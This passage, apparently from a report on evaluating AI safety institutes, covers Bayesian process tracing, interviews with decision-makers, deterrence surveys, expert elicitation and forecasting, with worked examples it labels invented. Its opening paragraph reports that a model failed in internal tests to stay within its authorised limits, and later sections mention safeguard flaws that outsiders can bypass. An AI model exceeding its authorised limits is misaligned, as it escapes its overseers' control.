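In a later case, the evidence points towards the developer. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. An institute claiming credit for the decision would have to pass a hoop test by showing that it had told OpenAI about the problem before OpenAI decided.

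The news report doesn't settle whether an institute prompted the decision, because OpenAI might not have mentioned a confidential warning. Suppose there was a 40% chance that reporters would hear only about internal tests if an institute had prompted the decision, and a 90% chance if it hadn't. The report would then cut the odds that the institute's claim is true by a little more than half.

The case suggests that OpenAI can find a serious problem itself and give up a planned release because of it. When OpenAI next fixes something after an institute's report, an evaluator might therefore start with slightly less than even odds that the report caused the fix. The adjustment should be small because a model that exceeds its authority is a different problem from a safeguard that an outsider can bypass.

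### A health campaign in Ghana

Praise costs a company very little. An admission that embarrasses the speaker is stronger evidence, and a campaign in Ghana produced one.

In March 2011 Oxfam and several Ghanaian groups published a report criticising Ghana's national health insurance scheme and putting its coverage at only 18% of the population. According to MyJoyOnline's *NHIA Oxfam report is misleading and mischievous*, the head of the insurance authority called the report inaccurate and a deliberate attempt to tarnish an African initiative. The following year, the health ministry's chief director told an international meeting in Geneva that the report had been "very helpful". MyJoyOnline quotes him as saying it had prompted the government to cut its own coverage figure from 67% to 34%.

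Suppose, using invented figures, that an official would make such an admission 20% of the time if the report had prompted the revision and 1% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 20, compared with 1.3 for a developer's public thanks. But the official was speaking in a session about how governments monitor health coverage, where he may have wanted to seem open to criticism. If that raises the 1% to 4%, the ratio falls to 5.

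The strength of the evidence also depends on how the claim is worded. The official's statement is good evidence that the report prompted a revision. It counts against a claim that the government accepted the campaigners' estimate, because 34% is nearly double 18%. It provides almost no evidence that more Ghanaians received health care.

Oxfam commissioned an evaluation of the campaign, carried out in January 2013 and published as *Effectiveness review health for all towards free universal health care in Ghana*. As far as Befani knows, this was the first use of process tracing to evaluate a development programme. She and the evaluator Gavin Stedman-Bryce later reworked it with Bayes' rule and called the result Contribution Tracing. It includes a symbolic trial of the contribution claim. They argue that the method makes evaluators more precise about their claims and less likely to favour evidence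 that confirms them.

In *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Davies recommends their article but raises some problems. Davies, an evaluator who took their training course, worries that readers who can't follow the calculations will have to trust the evaluator, when part of the reason for using the method was to avoid that. He also asks what happens to claims that fail. If an institute tests 20 claims and publishes only the three that reach 98%, each figure may be correct, but readers will get a badly inflated impression of the institute, so the report should include the other 17 as well.

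### Does the arithmetic help?

The sharpest criticism of Bayesian process tracing is *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020), which examines four claims made by the method's supporters. They say that it lets researchers draw causal conclusions while still revising their theories, that the order of the evidence doesn't matter, that it lets researchers fully examine rival explanations, and that it prevents confirmation bias and theories invented to fit the facts. Zaks accepts that the method is a useful framework for research that goes back and forth between theory and evidence, but concludes that it currently introduces more bias than it corrects.

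The calculations for the invented case lend some support to that conclusion. Three fairly ordinary pieces of evidence produced a probability of 98%. It dropped to 93% when the calculation allowed for overlap between them, and to 75% when it included a second rival explanation. An evaluator who stopped at 98% would have reported a precise figure that was much too high, and many readers would have trusted it more than a cautious paragraph. The order of the evidence doesn't change the result of multiplying fixed numbers, but Befani's experience suggests that it does affect people's estimates of those numbers.

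Bennett, Charman and Fairfield take a much more positive view in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021). Part of their reply concerns explanations that can both be true. Bayes' rule compares accounts of which only one can be correct, but an institute's report and a developer's own work may both have contributed to a fix. The evaluator can therefore compare three accounts, in which only the report mattered, only the developer's own work mattered, or both did. Bennett and colleagues also stress that Bayes' rule always holds, because it just rearranges the rule for the probability of two things both being true.

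That defence is correct, but it concerns Bayes' rule and not the numbers people put into it. Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, concede that turning qualitative evidence into figures involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness" and that a full calculation may be impractical for complex cases. They still regard Bayesian probability as the ideal that less formal reasoning should try to follow. Bennett himself concludes that the explicit use of Bayes' rule in evaluation holds "promise, but not yet proof".

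Bennett has a good answer to the charge that process tracing means inventing theories to fit the facts. A doctor who suspects a rare illness because of an odd test result orders a different test on the same patient. Similarly, if a ticket leads an evaluator to suspect that a private firm reported the flaw first, the evaluator can fairly test that idea against the firm's dated emails, even though the idea came from the same case.

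The arithmetic seems worth doing for an institute's most important claims, mainly because it shows which evidence matters. In the invented case, it showed that the ticket was worth far more effort than the press release. The final percentage deserves much less trust, and an institute that publishes it should also publish the probabilities behind it. The evaluator will estimate those probabilities more honestly before opening the developer's records, and should write them down then, because someone who has just found a citation will easily believe that a coincidence is very unlikely.

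### What a traced chain leaves open

Even a perfect trace would not show how much risk an institute removed. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the British research institute IIED, states that the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate a programme's net effect. Befani and Mayne likewise aim to increase confidence that a programme had an effect, without measuring the size of that effect.

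Suppose the institute reports the same kind of flaw to two developers a week before each releases a model. Both start work that day and cite the report in their tickets, and neither has any earlier record of the flaw. The evidence that the report prompted the work is equally strong in both cases. But Developer A had scheduled its own search for that kind of flaw for the next morning and would have found it, while Developer B had no plans to look and would have left it open all year. If the flaw carries a 5% yearly chance of serious misuse, the figure invented earlier, the institute removed 5 percentage points of risk at Developer B and none at Developer A.

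Process tracing can narrow the uncertainty a little, because Developer A's calendar would show the planned search. But the engineers cancelled the search once they had the institute's report, so the calendar would not show whether it would have succeeded.

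## Asking decision-makers what they would have done

Developer A's engineers know things about the search they cancelled that their calendar doesn't show, including which tests they meant to run, how much time they had and how often similar searches had worked before. People rarely write down plans they dropped or options they rejected, so an evaluator usually has to ask about them.

Decision-makers can answer more reliably about their own choices than about what their organizations would have discovered. A release manager can say with some authority whether the company would have delayed a launch over a known flaw, because that was the manager's own choice. The manager can only forecast whether the company would have discovered the flaw, since discovery is not a choice, and an outside expert might make a better forecast.

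### Whom to ask

At an AI developer, the safety staff know what the company had tested, and the release staff know how much time was left. Suppose the head of safety is sure her team would have found the flaw before release, but the release manager remembers that testing was due to end two days after the institute's report arrived. The evaluator can then ask the narrower question of what the team could have found in two days.

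When an institute advises a government, the minister can say what was persuasive, but officials know which options were already under consideration. Prime Minister Burnham announced his AI committee on the day he quoted AISI's letter. If a civil servant had drafted a proposal for such a committee months earlier, they would be a better witness than Burnham.

Evaluators should also interview people who rejected the agency's advice. If they speak only to people who followed it, they will hear a string of successes and may not notice if most of the advice had no effect. People who rejected the advice can also describe what they did instead. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests, so Anthropic's staff could say whether they added any testing to compensate. Their answer would be more reliable than another developer's guess about how it would manage without AISI,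 because it would describe something that happened.

### Mergers and cartels that never happened

British competition officials have asked companies about abandoned plans on a much larger scale. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT) could count the cartels it broke up but not the ones that companies never formed for fear of being caught, so it commissioned surveys from Deloitte in 2007 and London Economics in 2011. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which took over the OFT's competition work in 2014, reviews both surveys in *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017).

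Deloitte interviewed 30 lawyers, economists and companies, then surveyed 234 senior competition lawyers and 202 companies by telephone. London Economics surveyed 809 companies and 27 legal professionals. Both firms compared the number of plans that people had abandoned or significantly changed because of competition law with the number of cases the OFT had pursued over the same period. The table gives the number of plans per case, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The 2011 figures cover only companies with more than 200 employees.

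| Type of plan | Lawyers, 2007 | Companies, 2007 | Companies, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels | 4.6 (3.5–5.7) | 16 (9–24) | 28 (16–41) |
| Other commercial agreements | 7.4 (3.9–10.9) | 29 (17–41) | 40 (21–58) |

The intervals for companies overlap, so the higher figures for 2011 don't show that deterrence grew. The gap between lawyers and companies in 2007 is too large to be due to chance. Deloitte attributed it to companies dropping many plans before a lawyer hears about them.

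Asked about mergers, lawyers reported at least five abandoned or changed for each one that the authorities blocked or changed. But companies said they had taken outside legal advice in only 25% of the cases where they abandoned or changed a merger on competition grounds. If lawyers saw only a quarter of these mergers, the true ratio was about 20 to 1.

Deloitte also suggested that more lawyers work on a published OFT case than on an agreement that a client drops. If four lawyers worked on each published case and one on each dropped agreement (invented figures), the lawyers' answers would put the ratio of dropped agreements to published cases at a quarter of its true value.

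An AI developer's government-relations team may be in the same position as the lawyers. It will know about the flaws that led to meetings with the institute, but perhaps not about the ones engineers fixed in advance because they expected government testers to look for them.

### What the ratios leave out

The economist Veljanovski (2014) called the survey evidence for the OFT's deterrent effect "flawed and not credible". According to the CMA, he objected that the ratios included harmless agreements companies had dropped by mistake, that companies may have feared the European Commission as much as the OFT, and that some respondents knew little about the law. London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011) gives some support to the last point, since only about half of large businesses described themselves as fairly or very knowledgeable about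 the basic aspects of competition law.

Veljanovski also objected that the surveys measured the average effect of enforcement, not what a few more cases would add. Judging a budget cut as if the alternative were having no agency at all is the same mistake. In a later evaluation for the CMA, the consultancy DotEcon asked about the effects of four particular cases, which is closer to the decision an authority makes when choosing what to investigate.

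A Dutch survey of 97 advisers, mostly lawyers, and 512 companies covered harmless agreements directly. The advisers reported 879 cases in which a client was unsure whether a plan was legal. They thought the law had deterred something that would have been good for competition in 106 of those cases (12%). AI developers might similarly drop a useful feature to satisfy an institute, so interviewers should ask what else a company gave up when it followed the institute's advice.

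The Dutch survey also asked about other reasons for dropping a plan. Companies said they had abandoned 58% of the mergers they considered because the deals weren't attractive enough, and only 5% because they expected the authorities to object. If the survey had asked only about the authorities, some people would probably have named them as the reason for dropping a deal that was unattractive anyway.

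Counts of abandoned plans can also become claims about money saved. According to the National Audit Office's *Progress report on maintaining competition in markets* (2009), the OFT estimated that its enforcement directly saved consumers £77 million a year, and its consultants, Deloitte, estimated that the deterrent effect was at least five times the direct impact. That would add at least £385 million a year. But Deloitte's ratios counted mergers and agreements, not the harm they would have done. If the abandoned plans were half as harmful on average as the ones the OFT stopped, a ratio of five to one would mean a deterrent effect of only two and a half times the direct impact. The abandoned plans might also have been more harmful, because companies have most reason to drop the plans that are most likely to attract an investigation.

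The CMA acknowledges in the summary of its review that the ratios are imprecise and do not measure avoided harm, but its *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement*, published in January 2025, still relies on them. Other evidence supports the general conclusion that deterrence matters more than direct enforcement. *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, by the economists Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, uses evidence from cartels that had operated legally to estimate what would happen without enforcement. Their best estimate is that enforcement deters two thirds of the potential harm, and their cautious estimate is half.

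An agency that commissions such a survey has an interest in the result. The Lawyer's *OFT chief claims newly found credibility* called the 2007 survey a strong bargaining card for the OFT's budget talks, although the OFT's chief executive replied that the talks had already closed. The ratio for mergers can be 5 to 1 or 20 to 1 depending on whose answers are used, so an agency should say in advance whose it will use.

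### Free riders

Energy companies and public bodies in the US pay customers to install efficient equipment, such as better boilers. Some customers are free riders, who would have bought the same equipment without the payment. Evaluators subtract the free riders' savings from the total to find the net share, the part that the programme caused. Froio, Kumar and Felder (2020) reviewed 120 evaluations from 2006 to 2018 and found that most estimates of free riding came from surveys.

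*Energy Trust Free Ridership Methodology* (Degens, Castor and Kociolek, 2013) describes how Energy Trust, an Oregon organisation that pays for energy savings, estimates whether a customer was a free rider. Interviewers phone customers about a month after the payment arrives and ask what they would have done without the programme. The answer scores 1 if they would have done exactly the same thing, 0.5 if they would have chosen something less efficient, and 0 if they would have done nothing that saved much energy. Customers also rate the programme's influence from 1 to 5, where a rating of 5 scores 0 and a rating of 1 scores 1. Energy Trust treats the average of the two scores as the chance that the customer was a free rider.

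Suppose a customer says they would have bought a somewhat less efficient boiler without the programme, which scores 0.5, and rates the programme's influence at 4, which scores 0.25. The average is 0.375, so the programme gets the remaining 62.5% of the credit.

Some customers call the programme critical but also say they would have done exactly the same without it. Degens and colleagues assume that people are truthful, and they weight both answers equally, so such a customer counts as half a free rider. This method is transparent, but it gives the same score to a customer who may have misunderstood a question and to one who gave two middling answers.

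The rule also favours the programme. Customers rate several influences, including the payment, the programme's staff, and contractors or salespeople, but only the highest rating counts. A customer persuaded entirely by a salesperson could therefore give the programme a perfect influence score.

If a business tells Energy Trust that it would have done exactly the same thing anyway, the interviewer asks whether it would have found the money for the full cost. If the business says no, the interviewer treats its first answer as "don't know". If an AI developer claims it would have fixed a flaw anyway, an evaluator could similarly ask whether it had engineers free to do the work.

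### The same answers, scored in different ways

In the invented case of the safeguard flaw, suppose the developer estimates a 0.6 chance that it would have fixed the flaw without the institute's report. It also estimates that such a fix would have had a 0.8 chance of being as thorough as the actual one and a 0.5 chance of coming as soon.

Multiplying these answers gives the chance that the developer would have made the same fix at the same time, which is

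0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

The institute then gets the remaining 76% of the credit. If the evaluator averages the answers instead, the result is 0.63 and the institute gets 37%, about half as much credit for the same evidence.

Neither rule is right in general. Multiplying gives the institute full credit if the developer was certain to make the same fix a day later, and averaging gives it too little if the developer had no chance of making any fix. With answers of 0, 0.8 and 0.5, averaging would give the institute 57% of the credit for a fix that depended entirely on its report.

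It is better to work out how much risk each possibility would have left. Suppose a less thorough fix would have left half the risk, and a late one would have come 30 days after release. Over the model's first year, the developer acting alone would have left all the risk with a probability of 0.4. If it did make a fix, it would have left about 14% of the risk on average, assuming that thoroughness and timing are independent. The institute's share is

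0.4 + 0.6 × 0.14 ≈ 0.48,

or 48%. If an open flaw carries a 5% yearly chance of serious misuse, as before, the institute removed about 2.4 percentage points of risk. Multiplying would have given 3.8 points and averaging 1.8.

In this calculation, the institute's share rises from 48% to 68% if "late" means 300 days instead of 30. The interviewer should therefore ask the developer for a date, or a range of dates, instead of just the chance that the fix would have been late.

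Disagreement over scoring is partly about what the net share should measure. *Chapter 21*, a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), says the definition of net savings "remains an unsettled topic". Froio and colleagues warn against adding percentages without first converting them to a common unit. Suppose a developer would have made nine of ten fixes without the institute, but the tenth provides 80% of the risk reduction. The institute then caused 10% of the fixes but 80% of the risk reduction.

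### Running the interviews

The first interview should take place soon after the decision. Energy Trust phones customers within about a month, partly because they still remember what happened and partly because the person most involved is more likely to answer. Staff at AI developers change jobs often, and a year later the engineer who made a fix may work for a competitor.

The interviewer should ask for the history of the decision before naming the agency. An engineer, for example, could describe when the team began to worry about a safeguard, what it planned to do, and what changed the plan. If the engineer mentions the agency without prompting, that is much stronger evidence of its influence than a "yes" to "Did the agency's report help?"

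Suppose, again with invented figures, that an engineer would mention the report unprompted 50% of the time if it had led to the fix and 10% of the time if it hadn't. An unprompted mention then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the interviewer asks about the report directly, the engineer might credit it 90% of the time if it had led to the fix and 60% if it hadn't, a ratio of only 1.5. The direct question is still worth asking afterwards, because an engineer who says the report made no difference gives stronger evidence against the claim than one who just doesn't mention it.

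After covering the history, the interviewer can ask what would have happened otherwise. "What would you have done if this report had never arrived?" is a different question from "What would you have done if the institute didn't exist?", because a developer that expected no government testing might have prepared differently from the start. The question should match the comparison the evaluator chose at the outset.

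The evaluator should interview several people separately, before they can agree on a shared account. If one person says the fix would have taken a day and another says a month, the evaluator should find out what each had in mind, because averaging the answers would hide why they differ. The first may have been thinking of blocking one phrasing and the second of retraining the model. The evaluator should then check the answers against tickets, calendars and other records, using the tests from process tracing.

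### Hiding the agency's name

Under the Qualitative Impact Protocol, which researchers at the University of Bath developed for evaluating aid programmes, neither the interviewers nor the people they interview know which programme the study is about. An interviewer might ask a farmer how the family's income, food and health have changed over the past few years, and what caused each change.

An analyst who does know the programme then sorts the answers. If the farmer names the programme as the cause of a better harvest, the link is explicit. If the farmer credits new seed, and the programme distributed that seed through a local shop, the link is implicit. The analyst also records causes unrelated to the programme, such as good rain, which gives the evaluator a list of rival explanations that did not come from the agency.

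Hiding the name makes it harder for people to flatter the programme or exaggerate their need for it. However, the method doesn't measure the size of an effect. If 15 of 24 farmers mention the seed, it probably mattered to many of them, but the count doesn't show how much more they harvested.

The method would be harder to use at an AI developer, because the staff deal with only a few government testers and might quickly guess who was asking. An interviewer also needs enough technical knowledge to follow the answers, and people with that knowledge often know the institute. A university could run a partly blinded version by asking staff to describe every major change to a model's safeguards in the past six months and what led to each. The university could tell staff that it was withholding the sponsor's name until the end, which would be more honest than inventing another purpose for the study.

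### Why the answers may be wrong

A flaw looks obvious once someone has explained it, so engineers tend to overestimate their chance of finding it themselves. When asked, they often answer confidently but with little detail. An engineer who names the test that would have caught the flaw, and the colleague due to run it, is more believable than one who says "we would have got there".

Politeness leads people to praise whatever the interviewer seems to care about, so they may give every report the same high rating. The evaluator can test for this by asking about a report that arrived after the developer had fixed the flaw. If staff call that report influential too, their other ratings are weak evidence of influence.

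Pride usually biases answers in the other direction, because a safety team exists to find flaws and won't enjoy saying that outsiders found one it would have missed. If the team is much more confident than the engineers who made the fix that it would have found the flaw, pride is a likely reason, although the team may know more about its own plans. Its record can help settle the question. If only three of the last 20 flaws that outsiders reported were already on the team's list, a claim that it would have found nearly all of them is hard to accept.

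The company also has interests that could bias its answers. A developer has a reason to make the institute look effective if it hopes voluntary testing will head off stricter laws, or to say it learned nothing from the tests if it finds them slow and intrusive. An evaluator might suspect either motive if staff in different teams use the same phrases, or if their answers change when a new law is under discussion.

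Legal risk could discourage either developer from answering frankly. Jann, Krumpal and Wolter (2019), in *Social Desirability Bias in Surveys*, note that people asked about sensitive subjects may fear the consequences of admitting that they broke a norm. If a developer says "without the institute, we would have released a model that helped people make biological weapons", a future opponent could use that statement against it in court. The same fear could have led companies in the OFT surveys to underreport abandoned cartels.

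These pressures can combine in one interview. Staff may call the institute a valuable partner and then insist that they would have found each flaw themselves. Energy Trust's rule would give the institute half the credit for each fix. The interviewer would do better to point out the conflict and ask which reports, if any, made the partnership valuable. If nobody can name one, the staff were probably just being polite.

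An evaluator can also measure how far to trust the answers. In the invented example of two separate searches, the developer had independently found 60% of the flaws the institute found. If the developer's staff had guessed 90% before comparing the lists, the evaluator would know to lower their later guesses.

NREL describes an experiment that an institute could adapt. Customers who sign up for an energy programme agree to be randomly assigned to join now or later, and those who wait show what people do without the programme. With the developer's agreement, an institute could delay a random half of its reports on minor flaws by two weeks and count how many of those flaws the developer found in the meantime. NREL warns that people who know they will join later may put off things they would otherwise have done. Similarly, a developer that knows a report is coming may search less thoroughly.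 The institute could not responsibly delay reports on serious flaws, so the experiment would exclude the flaws that matter most.

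## Asking experts to estimate the counterfactual

A developer's engineers can say what they would have searched for without an institute's report, but not whether a criminal would have used the flaw or whether anyone would have been harmed. The criminal might know, but evaluators can't interview attackers who never acted. When no participant can know how likely the harm was, an evaluator has to ask outsiders who study attackers, disease outbreaks or whatever else the harm depends on.

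Experts should estimate the counterfactual only where better evidence is lacking. For example, if an institute and a developer list flaws separately, the overlap between their lists is a better guide than a panel's opinion to what the developer would have found.

### From one question to a combined estimate

Few people could sensibly answer "How much harm did this report prevent?", so the evaluator first breaks the question into parts. In the invented case of the safeguard flaw, the experts need to estimate the chance that everyone else would have missed the flaw during the model's first year, the chance that someone would then have exploited it, and the chance that serious harm would have followed. Each estimate assumes the earlier events happened.

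The question needs careful wording because experts may interpret the same term differently. One expert may think "exploited" covers a teenager who copies a trick from a forum, while another counts only a group that obtains usable instructions for a weapon. Their estimates could differ tenfold even if they agree about the facts.

The evaluator then chooses experts suited to each part of the estimate. Professional testers know how often flaws escape notice, but they may know little about how terrorists choose their methods. The panel should include people who disagree, and the agency's staff should not dominate it, because they have an interest in a high estimate.

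Next, the experts train on questions with known answers. Most people give ranges that are too narrow, and the practice shows experts how often the truth falls outside theirs. Each expert then answers the real questions alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values before a best estimate, because people who start with a best estimate tend to set their range too close to it.

Next, the experts see everyone's estimates without names and discuss why they differ. Suppose one expert put the chance of exploitation at 0.3 and another at 0.02, and they find that the first was counting failed attempts. After settling on a definition, they might privately revise their answers to 0.12 and 0.05. They don't have to agree, because a forced consensus would hide uncertainty the budget-holder needs to know about.

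Finally, the evaluator combines the second-round answers, either by averaging them or by giving more weight to experts with better records.

### Cooke's method and the IDEA protocol

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of weighting experts by performance. Alongside the real questions, experts answer perhaps ten test questions whose answers only the evaluator knows. For each one, they give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

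These three values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert would find 5% of the true answers in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Cooke measures the mismatch as

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, and pᵢ is the expected share. The accuracy score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score for narrow ranges, and it drops to zero if accuracy falls below a cutoff.

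Suppose that, of ten true answers, one falls in Expert A's lowest band, four in each middle band and one in the highest. This gives A an accuracy score of about 0.83. Expert B gives narrower ranges, and three answers fall in B's lowest band, two in each middle band and three in the highest, for a score of about 0.002. Even if B scores twice as high as A for narrowness, A gets more than 99% of the weight, so an expert can't gain much by sounding precise.

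The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") relies more on discussion. Experts estimate privately, discuss their estimates and then revise them privately, as described above, and the evaluator usually gives each expert equal weight. Experts also state how confident they are that their range contains the truth, so that the evaluator can adjust all the ranges to the same level of confidence. Cooke's method traditionally skips the second round of estimates. An evaluator can combine the two methods by adding test questions to IDEA.

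Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 studies that used Cooke's method. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when scored on the same questions used to set the weights. In a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines accuracy and narrowness. They won because their ranges were much narrower, but equal weights did better on accuracy alone. An agency that worries about false precision might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

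*Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming et al., 2018) describes a test in which 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second round improved the estimates further.

People who developed the methods took part in both of these evaluations, which used questions with known answers and did not compare Cooke's method with IDEA directly. IDEA is probably the better starting point for an AI safety institute, because a panel is likely to disagree about definitions and few test questions resemble a biological attack.

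### The Coast Guard's percentage

Unlike most agencies, the US Coast Guard reported a single percentage for how much it had reduced the risk of maritime terrorism. It had no record of attacks on American ports to measure its work against, so it asked its own staff to estimate the figure.

GAO's *Security Risk Model Meets DHS Criteria* (2011), a review by Congress's auditors, describes a two-step calculation by the Coast Guard. The agency first estimated the "raw risk" that would exist if it did nothing. Most of this estimate came from a computer model that combined the chance of an attack, its chance of success and its consequences for more than 28,000 targets, such as ferries and oil refineries. Experts then estimated the probability that the Coast Guard's patrols, surveillance and regulations would fail to prevent the attack in each of 16 scenarios.

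A simplified example with two scenarios and invented figures shows how this produces a percentage. Suppose a boat bomb accounts for 60 units of raw risk and a hijacked ferry for 40. If the experts think the Coast Guard would fail to stop 70% of boat bombs and 90% of hijackings, 42 and 36 units remain. The Coast Guard has therefore removed 22 of the 100 units, or 22%. If the experts had put both chances of failure ten percentage points higher, the result would have been 12%.

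The published percentage covered only the risk that the Coast Guard could influence, which its officials had estimated in 2005. If that risk was half of all maritime terrorism risk, reducing it by 22% would reduce the total by only 11%.

*Detailed Information on the Coast Guard*, a federal assessment of the port security programme, gives the results for 2005 to 2007, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG FY08 Performance Report* gives those for 2008.

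| Fiscal year | Target | Reported reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | None | 14% |
| 2006 | 14% | 18% |
| 2007 | 15% | 15% |
| 2008 | 15% | 20% |

From 2006 to 2010 the reported figure ranged from 15% to 31%, and the Coast Guard met or beat its target every year. The federal assessment also divided the percentage by the programme's cost. The result fell from 14.2 percentage points per $1 billion in 2006 to 6.6 in 2007, when the Coast Guard met its target for reducing risk but badly missed its target for efficiency.

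In 2010 the Coast Guard improved its model to account for the locations of its boats and aircraft and to compare the value of patrols with that of regulations. It also increased the number of experts from 26, mostly from headquarters, to 46 from across the service. The federal assessment had listed targets of 27% for 2011 and 26% for 2012, but under the new method both rose above 44%. Ports had not become much safer, so most of the difference between the 2010 and 2011 figures came from the change in method.

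GAO called the attempt to measure outcomes a positive step but doubted that the percentage could track progress, because it relied largely on the subjective judgments of Coast Guard staff, which outsiders could not easily check. The Coast Guard had once planned to invite external experts, and a reviewer had recommended it. Officials told GAO that outsiders would need too much time to learn about the Coast Guard's operations, which is a weak excuse for a programme that costs over $1 billion a year.

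GAO also objected to reporting a single number. A 2009 review by researchers at the University of Southern California had found that the model seemed to leave out important uncertainties and imply too much precision. Unlike the old model, the new one could produce a range, but the Department of Homeland Security's reporting system accepted only single values. GAO suggested putting the range in an explanatory note, and the Coast Guard agreed to look for a way to report one.

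Experts may also have disagreed about what they were estimating. Part of their task was to judge how far the Coast Guard had reduced the threat of attack, which depends heavily on deterrence. Palin, Hall and colleagues (2012), in *Deterrence and the United States Coast Guard*, interviewed staff from all the service's mission areas and found no consistent definition of deterrence. Many thought that a patrol only moved an attack to another time or place. An expert who held that view should have given patrols less credit than one who thought they prevented attacks altogether.

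In 2010 the department's leaders left the measure out of the department's main set of performance measures because they thought the public would not easily understand it. The Coast Guard was still calculating it for 2015, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Enhance Performance Information Transparency and Monitoring* (2017). Between 2011 and 2015 the agency met its target in some years and missed it in others, and gave "revised modeling estimates" as a reason for both. An independent check in 2012 rated the quality of the data as adequate or good, but experts' opinions can be wrong even when they are recorded well.

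### What the flaw report was worth

An AI safety institute could repeat most of these mistakes with a much simpler calculation. Suppose a panel considers the invented safeguard flaw and gives a 0.4 chance that everyone else would have missed it, a 0.1 chance that someone would then have exploited it, and a 0.02 chance that serious harm would have followed. If that harm would have cost £500 million, the expected loss avoided is

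0.4 × 0.1 × 0.02 × £500 million = £400,000.

These inputs are also invented, and they replace the single 5% chance of serious misuse used in earlier examples. The panel also gives a low and a high value for each input.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Result if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else misses the flaw | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | £200,000 to £700,000 |
| Someone exploits it | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | £80,000 to £1.2 million |
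| Serious harm follows | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.1 | £100,000 to £2 million |

The report was worth £10,000 with all three inputs low and £10.5 million with all three high, which is 1,050 times as much. The chance of serious harm contributes most to this range, because its high value is 20 times its low one. The chance of exploitation varies by a factor of 15, and the chance that everyone else misses the flaw by a factor of only 3.5. An institute that studies only what the developer would have done is therefore working on the input that contributes least to the range.

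The two extremes exaggerate the uncertainty if the inputs are independent. Suppose the panel gives each input a 10% chance of being below its low value and a 10% chance of being above its high value. The chance that all three are below their low values is only 1 in 1,000. If each input's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an 80% range for the result runs from about £40,000 to £2.7 million. But the inputs may well be correlated, which would widen the range again. For example, an expert who thinks attackers are highly skilled will expect them both to exploit the flaw and to do serious damage with it.

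The estimate also depends on the order in which the evaluator combines the answers. Suppose three equally credible experts each believe one column of the table. Multiplying each expert's inputs and then averaging the results gives about £3.6 million. Averaging the inputs first and then multiplying gives about £1.3 million, because it ignores how each expert's answers are related. The first method is better when the experts hold different but coherent views. It also shows that most of the expected value comes from the pessimist's estimate, so the budget-holder should ask how credible the pessimist is.

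A range this wide can still settle some decisions. If the test that found the flaw cost £8,000, it was worth paying for even with the low inputs. If it cost £20 million, finding this flaw could not justify the expense on its own. At £500,000, whether the test was worth it depends on which inputs are right, and the institute should try to narrow the estimate before using it to defend the budget.

The institute may not need the total when choosing between two tests. If the tests would find flaws that are equally likely to be exploited and equally dangerous, but others would miss the first flaw with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2, the first test is worth three times as much. The uncertain chance of serious harm is the same for both, so it cancels out.

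All these figures are for the fix as a whole, and dividing the credit between the institute and the developer is a separate problem. They are also based on a fixed loss of £500 million, although a pandemic would cost far more.

### How well experts forecast AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, spend months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. An evaluator could therefore change an estimate of AI risk about eightfold just by choosing a different kind of expert.

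Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compared the forecasts with what AI systems had achieved by mid-2025 on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the specialists had given a 24.6% probability to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

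Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists did so by less. That doesn't mean they are also right about extinction, since knowing how fast models improve is different from knowing what people will do with them. The error also doesn't show whether an institute's estimate is likely to be too high or too low, because faster progress could make a flaw more dangerous but could also give developers better tools for finding it first.

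Another study by the same organisation, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), addressed a question much closer to the institute's. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% with a package of measures that included stronger AI safeguards and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. The experts thus believed that these measures could remove most of the added risk, but the estimate is for the whole package, so no single agency can claim all of the reduction. Most of the experts thought that models would not match the virologists until after 2030, but tests suggested that one had by spring 2025.

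### Scoring experts on events that do happen

Nobody can observe what would have happened that year if the institute had said nothing and the flaw had gone unfixed. Critics can fairly say that nobody can check estimates of this, so an expert who is bad at making them will never find out.

A partial remedy is to score the same experts on related events whose outcomes can be observed. Experts can predict whether a second team, searching the model without seeing the institute's report, will find the flaw within 30 days. They can also predict whether anyone will publish the same attack within 90 days of the fix, or whether the developer's logs will show someone trying it.

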